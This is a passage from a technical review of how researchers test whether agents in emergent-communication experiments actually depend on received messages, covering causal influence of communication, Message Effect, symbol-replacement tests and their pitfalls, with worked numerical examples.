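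Several later experiments, in different settings, found listeners that clearly depend on messages. Conflicting interests alone do not seem to prevent communication. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) used a modified sender-receiver game and found that standard training can produce communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to how cooperative the game is.

A single listener can use messages in some situations and ignore them in others, where they are redundant. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) studies an agent that navigates towards a goal while another sends it messages. The navigator's choices varied with the message. It moved forward 44 per cent of the time after one symbol and 63 per cent after another. The researchers then had the other agent send random messages whenever the navigator could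 see the goal. They concluded that the navigator ignores the messages at those moments and relies on what it sees. A score averaged over the whole task would combine those moments with the ones in which the navigator uses the messages.

Corrupting a message severely hurts performance when the message holds something the listener needs and cannot see. The robots in *Latent Telepathy* (2026) choose a route with the help of messages computed from another robot's perception. The researchers froze the trained policies and scored how often the routes were optimal. The score was 1.000 with intact messages, about 0.46 with random noise of the same scale, and 0.49 with genuine messages from other environments. These listeners evidently depended on the right message. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a significant drop in performance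 when random messages replaced those of trained agents. But in the matrix game, agents that had only ever received random messages earned as much as the others.

Unlike all these agents, language models can read before the game begins. The four models in *When Numbers Start Talking* played games with fixed payoffs and exchanged sequences of ten numbers before acting. In one-shot games, the receivers' actions depended measurably on numbers the agents had generated, but not on random numbers inserted from outside in the same format. The test measured only association, and the effect on cooperation varied unpredictably between models. Still, the result is evidence that the models listened in a kind of game where the small agents of 2019 did not even signal.

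When a language model's action matches its announcement, that is only weak evidence of communication. The same layers produce both, as in the matrix game, and the announcement is usually still in the model's context when it acts.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of language models play ten rounds of a game with fixed payoffs, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. On average, players switched action in 63.8 per cent of rounds without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Almost any extra text might have steadied the players, so Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with only the current message changed. In place of the partner's message, the model received its own message, unrelated text or nothing. For Qwen, one of the four models, these replays linked the steadier play to less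 uncertainty about the action within a round and less drift in the action probabilities between rounds. In a further experiment, the effect of a message about mutual benefit, compared with one about self-interest, depended on what the partner had done in the previous round.

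## Changing the message and watching the listener

The replays that Lorè and colleagues ran are an example of intervention. The researcher gives the listener the same observation and memory as before but a different message, then compares the action probabilities. Any difference between them is due to the message. Researchers can't make this comparison from a record of games if the speaker always sends the same symbol in a given situation.

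The researcher still has to choose which messages to deliver and how to turn the listener's responses into a score. Two scores published in 2019 differ in these choices, and the same listener can get 0 on one and a high value on the other.

### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) as a direct measure of positive listening, while Jaques and colleagues were developing a variant of it. The one-step version covers only the listener's next action:

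1. Draw a new game and give both agents their observations.
2. Read the probability of each symbol, $p(m)$, from the speaker's policy.
3. Give the listener each possible symbol in turn, without changing its observation, and read its action probabilities $p(a \mid m)$.
4. Calculate the mutual information between symbol and action for this one game.
5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

For $T$ games, numbered by $i$, this gives

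$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m,a} p_i(m)\,p_i(a \mid m)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a \mid m)}{p_i(a)}\,, \qquad p_i(a) = \sum_m p_i(m)\,p_i(a \mid m).$$

Instantaneous coordination uses the same kind of sum but pools all games into one table first. CIC keeps the games separate, so opposite responses in different games cannot cancel out. The XOR listener, which used every message but scored 0 on instantaneous coordination, scores the maximum of 0.693 nats on CIC. CIC also takes its probabilities directly from the two networks, which avoids the upward bias of estimating them from counts.

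Suppose the speaker in a game sends symbols 1 and 2 with equal probability. The listener goes left with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.2 after symbol 2, so it goes left with probability 0.55 overall. The sum has four terms.

| | Listener goes left | Listener goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 0.45 ln(0.9/0.55) = 0.2216 | 0.05 ln(0.1/0.45) = −0.0752 |
| Symbol 2 | 0.10 ln(0.2/0.55) = −0.1012 | 0.40 ln(0.8/0.45) = 0.2301 |

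They add up to about 0.275 nats. Knowing the symbol reduces the uncertainty about the action from 0.688 nats to 0.413.

Lowe and colleagues warn that researchers must account for everything else that can affect the listener's action. Otherwise a common cause, such as an earlier round that both agents remember, could link the message to the action. Accounting for these factors is easy in the basic matrix game, where the agents have no memory of earlier rounds. If the listener has memory, the researcher also has to restore the internal state it had when the message arrived.

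### CIC in the matrix game

Lowe and colleagues calculated CIC over 1,000 test games for each of five training runs. The last column of the table gives the logarithm of the number of actions, which is the most information any message can carry about an action. That column is not from their paper.

| Table size | Average CIC | Reported minimum | Games within 2% of the minimum | Highest possible mutual information |
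|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.408 | 1.386 | 89.3% | 0.693 |
| 4×4 | 1.797 | 1.792 | 97.9% | 1.386 |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 2.079 |

They describe the minimum as the value when changing the message does not affect the action probabilities. Because the averages are so close to this minimum, they conclude that the message did not affect the other agent's action in the vast majority of games.

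The reported values do not match the printed formula. The minimums equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, where 4, 6 and 10 are the numbers of symbols. But the formula gives a CIC of 0 if every symbol leads to the same action probabilities, because $p(a \mid m)$ then equals $p(a)$ and every logarithm in it is 0. All three averages are also higher than the formula allows. Lowe and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

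Their conclusion depends on the distance from the minimum, which averages 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 for the three sizes. If these distances are mutual information in nats, the 2 per cent margin allows more listening than it seems to. In the smallest game the margin is 0.028 nats, so the probability of an action could be 0.39 after one of two equally likely symbols and 0.61 after the other without exceeding the margin. The 10.7 per cent of games outside the margin could average up to about 0.2 nats, not far below the worked example. A few games of the smallest size may therefore have involved real listening, although too little to show in the rewards.

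### A speaker that always sends the same symbol

CIC weights each symbol by its probability under the speaker's policy. If the speaker is certain to send symbol 1 in a situation, then $p(1) = 1$ and $p(a) = p(a \mid 1)$, so CIC is 0. The listener's response to symbol 2 doesn't affect CIC, however different it might be.

This can hide a listener that depends completely on messages. The earlier speaker sends $m = s$, where $s$ is the situation, and the listener copies $m$. Changing the message always changes the action, but the speaker never varies its symbol within a situation, so CIC is 0 in both situations. In the referential game, CIC is also 0 if the speaker always uses one symbol for a given target and the listener always picks correctly, even though the listener could only guess without the symbol.

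Lowe and colleagues list a positive CIC as both sufficient and necessary for positive listening, but with the printed formula it is only sufficient. A message that never varies in a situation conveys nothing in that situation, which is one defence of the weighting. However, the listener can still learn from the message which situation it is in, and calculating the score separately for each situation leaves this out.

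The weighting might also have lowered the scores in the matrix game if the trained speakers mostly sent one symbol for a given pair of payoff tables. The comparison with scrambled messages doesn't have this weakness, and the rewards in that comparison hardly differed.

### Message Effect

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, compare the listener's response to the message it received with its average response to messages drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Their score, Message Effect, is

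$$\mathrm{ME}(m) = \sum_z p(z \mid m)\,\ln\frac{p(z \mid m)}{\tilde p(z)}\,, \qquad \tilde p(z) = \sum_{m'} \tilde p(m')\,p(z \mid m'),$$

where $m$ is the message the speaker sent, $m'$ a counterfactual message (one that the speaker could have sent instead) and $\tilde p(m')$ the uniform distribution. The response $z$ consists of the listener's choice and its own next message, so the score also counts influence that affects only the reply. The first formula is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

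For the listener in the worked example, Message Effect is 0.293 nats when the speaker sends symbol 1 and 0.258 when it sends symbol 2. The table shows how both scores change as the speaker becomes more predictable.

| Probability that the speaker sends symbol 1 | CIC | Average Message Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0.113 | 0.289 |
| 99% | 0.013 | 0.292 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.293 |

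In their supplement, Bouchacourt and Baroni explain why they avoid mutual information. They imagine an agent A that almost always says $u$ and otherwise says $v$, and an agent B that repeats whatever it receives. B depends entirely on A, but the mutual information is very low because nearly every exchange consists of two $u$'s. If A says $u$ 99 per cent of the time, the mutual information is 0.056 nats, while the Message Effect of $u$ is 0.693.

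Sampling makes this worse. In 37 per cent of samples of 100 exchanges, A would never send $v$, so B's response to it would not be observed. Bouchacourt and Baroni acknowledge that Lowe and colleagues avoid this by trying every possible message, but object that doing so takes a lot of computation when there are many. Even then, a rare message adds little to the score because its weight is so small. This matters particularly for their own agents, whose message distributions were very skewed.

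### The fruit-and-tools game

In each episode of Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, such as a knife and a spoon. The agents take turns either picking a tool, which ends the game, or continuing and sending one of ten symbols. Both get a reward of 1 if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit, and 0 if it isn't or if neither has chosen after 20 turns. The 31 kinds of fruit and 16 kinds of tool differ in properties such as having a pit or a blade.

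Bouchacourt and Baroni compared agents that exchanged real messages with agents that always received the same dummy message. The table gives the results for agents without memory, which retain only the latest message and their view of the fruit or tools.

| | No communication | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Success, kinds of fruit used in training | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| Success, new kinds of fruit | 84.0% | 94.5% |
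| Message Effect, fruit agent on tool agent | 0.133 | 5.0 |
| Message Effect, tool agent on fruit agent | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Games with two-way influence | 1.4% | 88% |

Guessing would succeed about half the time, but the agents can do better without communicating because some tools are better than others for most fruits. The fruit agent always continues, the tool agent picks whichever tool is usually more useful, and they succeed 84.8 per cent of the time.

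The gain of 12 percentage points is good evidence of communication. The agents that could not communicate had the same networks and still received an input on the channel, so extra capacity cannot explain the difference. All these averages exclude training runs that ended at or below 85 per cent on validation games, so they describe only pairs that learned the game well.

A game counts as having two-way influence if at least one message in each direction has a Message Effect above 0.1. Bouchacourt and Baroni set this threshold by judgement. They had considered using the average score of untrained agents, but it was extremely close to 0. The threshold seems low, since the fruit agent's average effect on the tool agent was 0.133 even for agents that had never received a real message. Only 1.4 per cent of their games counted, partly because the tool agent starts about half of them and picks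 a tool at once, so the fruit agent never receives a message.

With communication, the scores are so far above 0.1 that the exact threshold probably matters little, but their size is hard to interpret. If $\tilde p(z)$ averaged over all ten symbols, Message Effect could not exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats, because the sent symbol alone would make $\tilde p(z)$ at least a tenth of $p(z \mid m)$. Bouchacourt and Baroni instead drew ten counterfactual symbols at random. If they allowed repeats, about 35 per cent of these sets of ten would not have included the sent symbol, and the score has no upper limit in those cases. This could explain the averages of 5.0 and 3.9, which aren't directly comparable with CIC.

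Agents with memory succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time without communication and 97.4 per cent with it. Two-way influence rose from 3.8 to 78 per cent of games. Bouchacourt and Baroni found in example games that agents with memory could exchange information without symbols. For example, the tool agent might continue only if its first tool had a round end, and the fruit agent could then use the fact that it had continued. A fixed dummy message does not block this route. Message Effect does not count it, because the calculation holds fixed the sender's decision to continue, the listener's earlier state and the listener's own view. Bouchacourt and Baroni think this is why Message Effect scores were lower with memory.

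A trained agent also played with a copy of itself. Success fell to 67 per cent, well below the rate for agents that had never communicated. Each member of a pair had developed its own code, so the copy sent familiar symbols with the wrong meanings. The drop suggests that the listeners depended on which symbol arrived, although the members of a pair might also have differed in how they used their turns.

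### Messages the listener has never received

Agents without communication averaged 0.133, which shows a drawback of drawing symbols uniformly. These agents received only the dummy message in training, so they could not have learned what any of the ten symbols meant. Yet their behaviour changed when Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the dummy with random symbols to calculate the score. An unfamiliar symbol passes through weights that training never adjusted for it, so it may have almost any effect on behaviour.

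The same happens when a speaker uses only part of its vocabulary. In the referential game where the speaker used 2 of its 100 symbols, 98 per cent of uniform draws would be symbols that the listener had never received.

An invented example with ten symbols shows how much this can matter. The speaker sends symbol 1 in one situation and symbol 2 in another, and never uses the other eight. One listener goes left after symbol 1 and right after symbol 2. The other goes left with probability 0.9 after either symbol. Both listeners go left half the time after each unused symbol. The table shows the Message Effect calculated with three sources of counterfactual messages, assuming that the two situations are equally common.

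| Source of counterfactual messages | Listener that follows the symbol | Listener that treats both symbols alike |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's policy in the current situation | 0 | 0 |
| All ten symbols equally | 0.693 | 0.252 |
| Speaker's messages over all situations | 0.693 | 0 |

Drawing counterfactual messages from the speaker's policy misses the listener that follows the symbol. Drawing them uniformly gives the listener that treats both symbols alike almost as high a score as the one in the worked example, where the symbol moved the probability of going left from 0.9 to 0.2. Drawing from the messages that the speaker sends over all situations gives the right answer for both listeners. The listener knows these messages, but they do not depend on the current situation. Zhang and Emu use this test, among others, on latent messages between language models, and place their work in line with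 the 2019 studies.

Even a familiar symbol can form an unfamiliar combination with the pictures in a referential game. If neither picture shows a cat, the listener may never have received the symbol for cats alongside such pictures, and its response would partly reflect that unfamiliarity. In causal inference, the condition that avoids this problem is called common support. It requires the messages being compared to occur in the same kinds of situation. A speaker with a strict code violates this condition because it sends only one message in each situation. The researcher can then either accept some unfamiliar combinations or give up measuring the listener's response.

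*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports common support along with the effect of changing the message. In a game with a private target, the researchers replaced the message while holding the state fixed, over six runs of 100,000 decisions each. The receiver's action probability changed by 0.998 on average, and common support was 0.943. Because both figures are high, unfamiliar combinations of message and state probably account for at most a small part of the effect. The claim covers only this one designed task and depends on a further check that the agents had no private channel. The paper reports an earlier parity game only as a negative result.

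### Removing the channel and training without it

A much simpler test is to delete the messages of trained agents and watch the score. Lowe and colleagues advise against it because neural networks are very sensitive to changes in the kind of input they receive. A network may fail when zeros replace the messages, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

For example, the listener with equal columns, from the discussion of message weights, goes right with probability 0.98 after either symbol but 0.50 after a vector of zeros. Training stored part of its ordinary preference for going right in the message weights, which works as long as some symbol arrives every round. If right is the correct action, removing the channel cuts the listener's success from 98 to 50 per cent, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it relied on what the speaker sent.

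Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another from scratch without it. A new listener would learn through its bias to prefer going right, and would lose nothing. If the agents with the channel still do better, the messages probably helped. Bouchacourt and Baroni's fixed dummy message works well for this because it keeps the network the same size and the agents have all of training to get used to it.

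Retraining without a channel shows whether the channel helps agents learn to do well, but it doesn't examine the existing listener. Lowe and colleagues note that agents without a channel may earn the same reward by settling on a convention. For example, two agents that must meet could always go to the same place, while another pair could name a place each time and go there. Both pairs would earn the same reward, but changing a message would send a listener in the second pair to the wrong place. An equal score after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original listener ignored its messages.

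It also takes far more computation than an intervention. One training run of the fruit-and-tools game takes a million batches of 128 games, and each kind of run has to be repeated several times because results vary with the random starting weights. Changing the messages of a trained pair only requires running test games.

Ideally one would do both and also compare different replacements for the message. The receivers in *Auditability Is Not One Property* were right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message, 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one and 50.0 per cent with none. Shuffled messages are ordinary inputs for these receivers, so the receivers' failure on them shows that they needed the right message. If the score had dropped only when the message was missing, the cause could have been the unfamiliar input.

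Some agents encounter silence during training. Hu and Krishnamachari trained theirs over a simulated radio link on which interference and weak signals destroy some messages. Such agents have learned to act when an expected message fails to arrive, so switching off the channel at test time should give less misleading results. They may still never have played a whole game without messages.

### Effects that come later

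One-step CIC misses a message that the listener stores for later. Suppose a message arrives five steps before a fork, where the listener will go left with probability 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the message. The listener's next action is to walk straight ahead in either case, so one-step CIC is 0. The message's effect measured at the fork would be 0.275 nats, but averaging over ten steps, nine of which the message does not affect, would reduce this to 0.028.

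Lowe and colleagues suggest extending CIC by sampling. Instead of trying every message on every agent, one would take a small set of messages from the speaker's policy and measure how they change the behaviour of nearby agents over a limited number of steps. They left the details to future work. In a simulated game, one could do it as follows:

1. Save the state of the game and the memory of every agent when the message arrives.
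2. Deliver the original message, play on for a fixed number of steps, and record the listener's actions.
3. Restore the saved state, deliver another message, and play on again.
4. Repeat both many times and compare how often the listener takes each action at each step.

Chance alone will produce differences, because the agents choose partly at random. If the listener goes left half the time whatever message it receives, and the experimenter runs the rest of the game 100 times after each message, the difference between the two shares of left moves has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Comparing the first set of runs with a third set that uses the original message again shows how large such chance differences usually are.

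The results also become harder to interpret with each step. Once the listener has acted differently, it sees different things and may receive different replies, so its later actions could differ even if it has forgotten the message. This doesn't matter when measuring the message's total effect on the game. But to test whether the listener still remembers the message, one has to give it the same later observations and messages in both cases, and change only the memory that the original message left.

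### Long messages

With messages of five symbols from a vocabulary of ten, step 3 of the CIC calculation requires 100,000 passes through the listener's network for each game. Testing only a sample of messages reduces that number, but the choice of messages then matters even more. Most random sequences will be ones the listener has never received, and sampling from a consistent speaker's policy may produce the same sequence every time. Drawing messages from other games avoids both problems. One can also replace single symbols within a message.

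Researchers who study language models cannot list all possible messages. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses a "message rerun" to measure how a text message affects the receiving model's answer while the task and the earlier conversation stay fixed. It uses the log probability that the model assigns to each answer in a fixed set of candidates. If the log probability of an answer rises from −1.2 to −0.4, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.67.

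Log probabilities can exaggerate small effects. Raising an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases its log probability by 2.3, almost three times as much as in the example, though the model will hardly ever give that answer in either case. The probabilities are therefore worth checking too.

The researchers then copy selected internal activations of the listener to see whether they reproduce the effect. They also check whether the message corrected the listener's answer or reinforced an error the agents shared. CIC and Message Effect cannot distinguish these cases, since a listener misled by a message can score as high as one helped by it.

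### Many agents

In a larger group, a listener receives messages from several speakers at once. In *PIMAEX* (2025), every agent sends a discrete message at each step, and all agents receive the combined messages at the next step. To isolate one agent's influence on another, the method estimates how the receiver would have behaved if that agent had sent a different message. It uses the result to calculate a reward for influencing others. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) also includes causal influence in its training objective.

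Changing one message at a time keeps the computation manageable. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, so with ten possible symbols there are 900 combinations of speaker, listener and symbol to try at each step. Trying every combination of the nine messages that a single listener receives would take a billion passes.

Changing one message at a time can miss influence when messages overlap. Suppose a listener goes left if at least one of two speakers sends "left", and both do. Changing either message to "right" makes no difference, because the other is enough, so each speaker appears to have no influence. Yet the listener goes right if both messages are changed. Such overlap is likely in teams whose members see much of the same scene and report the same things. A researcher who finds that no single message matters should therefore change all the messages together before concluding that the listener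 ignores them.

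## Which symbols in a message the listener uses

If a listener's answer changes when the whole message changes, we still don't know which symbols affected it. The listener may rely on only three symbols in a message of 30. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) looked for the symbols that matter by changing one at a time.

### Replacing one symbol at a time

In their game, the speaker receives an input and describes it with a sequence of symbols followed by an end marker. The listener reads the sequence and names the input. The test applies to every message $m$ that the listener decodes correctly.

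1. Replace the symbol at position $k$ with another one, drawn at random from the vocabulary.
2. Give the altered message to the listener.
3. Set the score $\Lambda_{m,k}$ to 1 if the answer is now wrong and to 0 if it is still right.
4. Restore the message and repeat for the other positions, except the end marker, which the listener needs in order to answer.

Rita and colleagues call a symbol informative if its score is 1, meaning that the listener uses it. A symbol that identifies the input perfectly still scores 0 if the listener ignores it.

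Here is the test on an invented message of five symbols, which the speaker sends for input 41.

| Position replaced | Message delivered | Listener's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 8, 3, 12 | 41 | |
| 1 | 25, 8, 8, 3, 12 | 41 | 0 |
| 2 | 8, 31, 8, 3, 12 | 41 | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 19, 3, 12 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 8, 27, 12 | 160 | 1 |
| 5 | 8, 8, 8, 3, 6 | 77 | 1 |

Three averages summarise such scores for a whole set of $N$ messages:

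$$\Lambda_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_m \Lambda_{m,k}\,, \qquad L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \sum_k \Lambda_{m,k}\,, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_k \Lambda_{m,k}\,.$$

The score for position $k$, $\Lambda_k$, is the share of messages whose symbol at that position is informative, counting only the $N_k$ messages long enough to have one. The effective length, $L_{\text{eff}}$, is the average number of informative symbols in a message. The information density, $\rho$, is the average fraction of informative symbols among the $n_m$ symbols before a message's end marker.

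The message in the table has an effective length of 2 and a density of 0.4. Suppose the speaker's only other message has two symbols, of which only the first is informative. The code's effective length is then 1.5, the average of 2 and 1, and its density is 0.45, the average of 0.4 and 0.5. Position 1 scores 0.5, because its symbol is informative in one of the two messages. Position 5 scores 1, because its symbol is informative in the only message that has a fifth symbol.

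Replacing a symbol once at random gives only a rough result for that symbol. If half of the possible replacements would change the answer, the score is equally likely to show a change or no change. Like a probe's accuracy, the score also doesn't reflect changes in probability unless the most likely answer changes. One could avoid both problems by trying every replacement and recording the average drop in the probability of the right input.

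### Long messages with few informative symbols

Rita and colleagues used 1,000 inputs with power-law frequencies, much like those of words in a language. The most frequent input came up 13 per cent of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. Both agents were LSTMs, and messages could be up to 30 symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of 40 that included the end marker. In the same set-up, *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* had found that speakers wrote messages close to the maximum length and gave the longest ones to the most frequent inputs, the reverse of the pattern in human languages.

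Rita and colleagues compared these standard agents with a "lazy" speaker and an "impatient" listener, a pair they call LazImpa. The speaker receives a penalty for each symbol it sends, and the listener has to guess the input after each one. The table shows averages over all inputs and includes the optimal (shortest possible) code for comparison. Lengths include the end marker.

| | Message length | Effective length | Information density |
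|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 3.33 | 11% |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 2.67 | 60% |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 1.96 | 100% |

The paper in one sentence gives the standard agents' density as 19 per cent, but 11 per cent fits their lengths better, since 3.33 is about 12 per cent of 28.6. For the optimal code, which has no listener, Rita and colleagues counted every symbol as informative.

The standard agents put their informative symbols at the very end of their messages, and almost nothing before them affected the answer. The modified pair put the informative symbols first and the uninformative ones last.

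The early symbols may have mattered during training even if the trained listener doesn't use them. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* gave messages from trained speakers to 50 untrained listeners. On average, these messages produced hidden states that were farther apart than words from human languages or an optimal code did, so an untrained listener could tell the long messages apart more easily. Rita and colleagues also found that standard agents began to succeed only once their messages were longer than about 25 symbols.

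Density can change even when the listener uses about as many symbols as before. When Rita and colleagues made all inputs equally frequent, the modified pair's density rose from 60 to 81 per cent, while its effective length hardly changed (2.67 and 2.53). They explain that with unequal frequencies the length penalty acts mostly on the common inputs, so the rare ones keep longer messages. Density counts every message equally, however rare.

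### A listener that guesses after every symbol

A standard listener guesses the input once, after the end marker. The impatient listener applies the same output layer to its hidden state after each symbol to make a guess each time. Its training loss is the average error over all these guesses, so the loss is lower when it recognises the input earlier. At test time, only the guess at the end marker counts.

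Rita and colleagues used the series to find the first position at which the listener guessed correctly, and checked that its later guesses stayed correct. On average, the listener needed 2.74 of the about 4.5 symbols before the end marker, which is close to the effective length of 2.67 from the replacement test.

The two measures can differ for a single message. If the listener ignores the first symbol and recognises the input from the second, it needs two symbols, but the effective length is 1. A wrong symbol near the end might also change a guess that was already correct. That symbol would then be informative, even though the listener didn't need it.

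Early guesses cannot be used to examine an ordinary listener, because its output layer was trained only on the hidden state at the end of a message. Training a listener to guess early also changes the code that the speaker develops, as the four combinations of agents show.

| Speaker | Listener | Average message length | Place of the informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 29.6 | End |
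| Lazy | Standard | Close to 30 | End |
| Standard | Impatient | About 20 | Start |
| Lazy | Impatient | 5.49 | Start |

The length penalty shortened messages only when the listener was impatient. The penalty grows with accuracy, so that the agents can first find a code that works. With a standard listener, the informative symbols are at the end, so shortening a message lowers accuracy and the penalty disappears again.

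### Redundant symbols and unfamiliar messages

Symbols within a message can carry the same information, just as messages from several speakers can. Changing one symbol at a time then misses their effect on the listener. Suppose a speaker with 39 ordinary symbols sends (1, 1) for a cat and (2, 2) for a dog. The listener picks the cat if it receives more 1s than 2s, the dog if it receives more 2s than 1s, and otherwise guesses.

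| Message delivered | Listener's answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Cat |
| 17, 1 | Cat |
| 1, 17 | Cat |
| 17, 30 | Guess |

For either symbol, 37 of the 38 possible replacements leave the answer unchanged. Both symbols will almost certainly score 0, making the effective length 0 even though the listener has no other source of information.

Changing one symbol at a time could understate how much of a message the listener uses in the standard agents. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* reports that speakers in this set-up repeated the same symbol in a row far more often than its overall frequency would predict. Changing one symbol in a long run of repeats may do nothing even if the listener uses the run as a whole. The 11 per cent is therefore best read as the share of symbols that are individually necessary. One could check this directly by replacing all the uninformative symbols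 in a message together and seeing whether the listener still answers correctly.

Some agents learn to send redundant messages because their channel is unreliable. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) trained agents on a channel that hides some of the symbols. When the researchers then hid more and more symbols, up to five out of ten, accuracy fell only slightly. A test that changed one symbol at a time would probably have found few informative symbols in these messages.

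Unfamiliar messages can cause the opposite error, as they can when the whole message is replaced. Suppose another speaker sends (5, 1) for a cat and (5, 2) for a dog. The first symbol is always 5, so it cannot help the listener tell the two apart. But replacing it at random might produce (17, 1), which the listener has never received. If the listener's answer changes, the test wrongly counts the 5 as informative.

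In the experiment with 1,000 inputs, nearly every replacement produces an unfamiliar message, because the speaker uses at most 1,000 of an enormous number of possible sequences. Unfamiliar messages would tend to raise the score, so they can't explain the low density of the standard agents' code, but the 60 per cent for the modified pair might be somewhat too high.

Researchers who remove words from a text to find out which ones a model relies on face the same difficulty, because texts with missing words are unusual for the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on such texts, which made them much less unusual for it but also changes the model under study. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and has a second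 model write replacements for the words. The rewritten texts stayed within the range of normal input, whereas texts with erased or masked words often fell outside it for one of the models tested.

There is no ready-made model for editing messages in a learned code, but one could train a small network to fill gaps in the speaker's messages. If the 5 were removed from (5, 1), the network would put it back, and the listener's answer would stay the same, as it should. The network would also restore a 1 removed from (1, 1), so both symbols would have to be removed and filled in together to reveal a redundant pair.

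### Rules found in the messages alone

We can know that a listener uses the fourth symbol without knowing what that symbol represents. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) uses a four-step algorithm to search for rules that link patterns in messages to attributes of the input, such as a shape.

1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute.
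2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as a combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in all groups.

One analysis covered ten speakers that described pictures of two shapes. With one way of processing the pictures, seven of the ten positions in a message always held the same symbol. The symbols in the other three followed rules, such as the last symbol being 10 if both shapes were filled squares. No pattern indicated how the two shapes were placed relative to each other.

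The algorithm uses only the speakers' messages and the attributes of the pictures, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues do not test its rules on the listeners. A rule may therefore describe a regularity that no listener uses. This is a real possibility because the listeners found the right picture in only 23.5 per cent of rounds. To test the rule about filled squares, one could change the final 10 in a message and check whether the listener becomes less likely to choose a picture with two filled squares.

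Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, acknowledge the same restriction. Their algorithm has access to a collection of messages and meanings but, as they write, "not to the language users themselves". It finds the sequence of symbols and the piece of meaning with the highest mutual information, removes the pair from the data and repeats the search.

An earlier study, *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024), shows how much can be lost between the messages and the listener. The researchers trained agents to identify a number in a sequence by its position or its neighbours. They compiled a dictionary from the agents' messages by measuring how often symbols and meanings occurred together, then sent the listener messages taken or assembled from it. With the speaker's own messages, the agents had succeeded more than 98 per cent of the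 time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

| Message sent to the listener | Average success |
|---|---|
| Whole message for a position, such as "first in the sequence" | 90% |
| Whole message for a number and its place relative to the target | 36% |
| Message assembled from a part for the number and a part for its place | 30% |
| The same, without the part for the place | 22% |

Assembled messages worked much better for some pairs of agents than for others, and the best result was 78 per cent. The dictionary seems to be right about the position messages but explains little of how the listener handles the rest. Some failures may again come from unfamiliar combinations. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that certain parts may go together only in certain contexts, just as people say "pilot a plane" but not "pilot a car".

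### Injecting direction words

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to compile a dictionary by teaching their agents the words. Four agents hunt two prey on a grid, each seeing only the cells around it. During training, they learn from examples to describe where they see prey, using words such as "north" and "east". Swapping one direction word for another therefore produces a message the agents already know.

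The researchers put trained agents in an empty grid and told them that there was prey to the north, south, east or west. For each action $a$, they plotted the relative change in its probability $p$:

$$c(a) = \frac{p_{\text{message}}(a)}{p_{\text{no message}}(a)} - 1 .$$

If a message raises the probability of going up from 0.2 to 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction the message named. Different words favoured different movements, so the agents were reacting to which message they received and not just to receiving one. The test covered agents from a single team.

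The effect of "west" was less clear. Toquebiau and colleagues attribute this to the agents' existing tendency to go left when they received no message. The formula makes an increase look smaller when the starting probability is high. In an invented example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.2, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 1.0, although both add ten percentage points. An action that starts at 0.5 cannot score above 1 even if the message makes it certain. The weak result for "west" may therefore partly reflect the choice of scale. The raw probabilities, which the researchers also plot, are the better guide to how strongly the agents responded.

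## Training agents to score well on the measures

Most researchers apply the measures of listening to agents that have finished training. Some also add them to the training objective, so that agents earn reward for communicating as well as for doing the task. This can get agents to use a channel they had ignored, but it makes the measure much less useful as evidence.

### Rewarding the speaker for influence

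Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. In the version with messages, the reward for agent $k$'s choice of symbol is

$$r_t^k = \alpha\, e_t^k + \beta\, c_t^k\,, \qquad c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\,\big\Vert\,p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\big].$$

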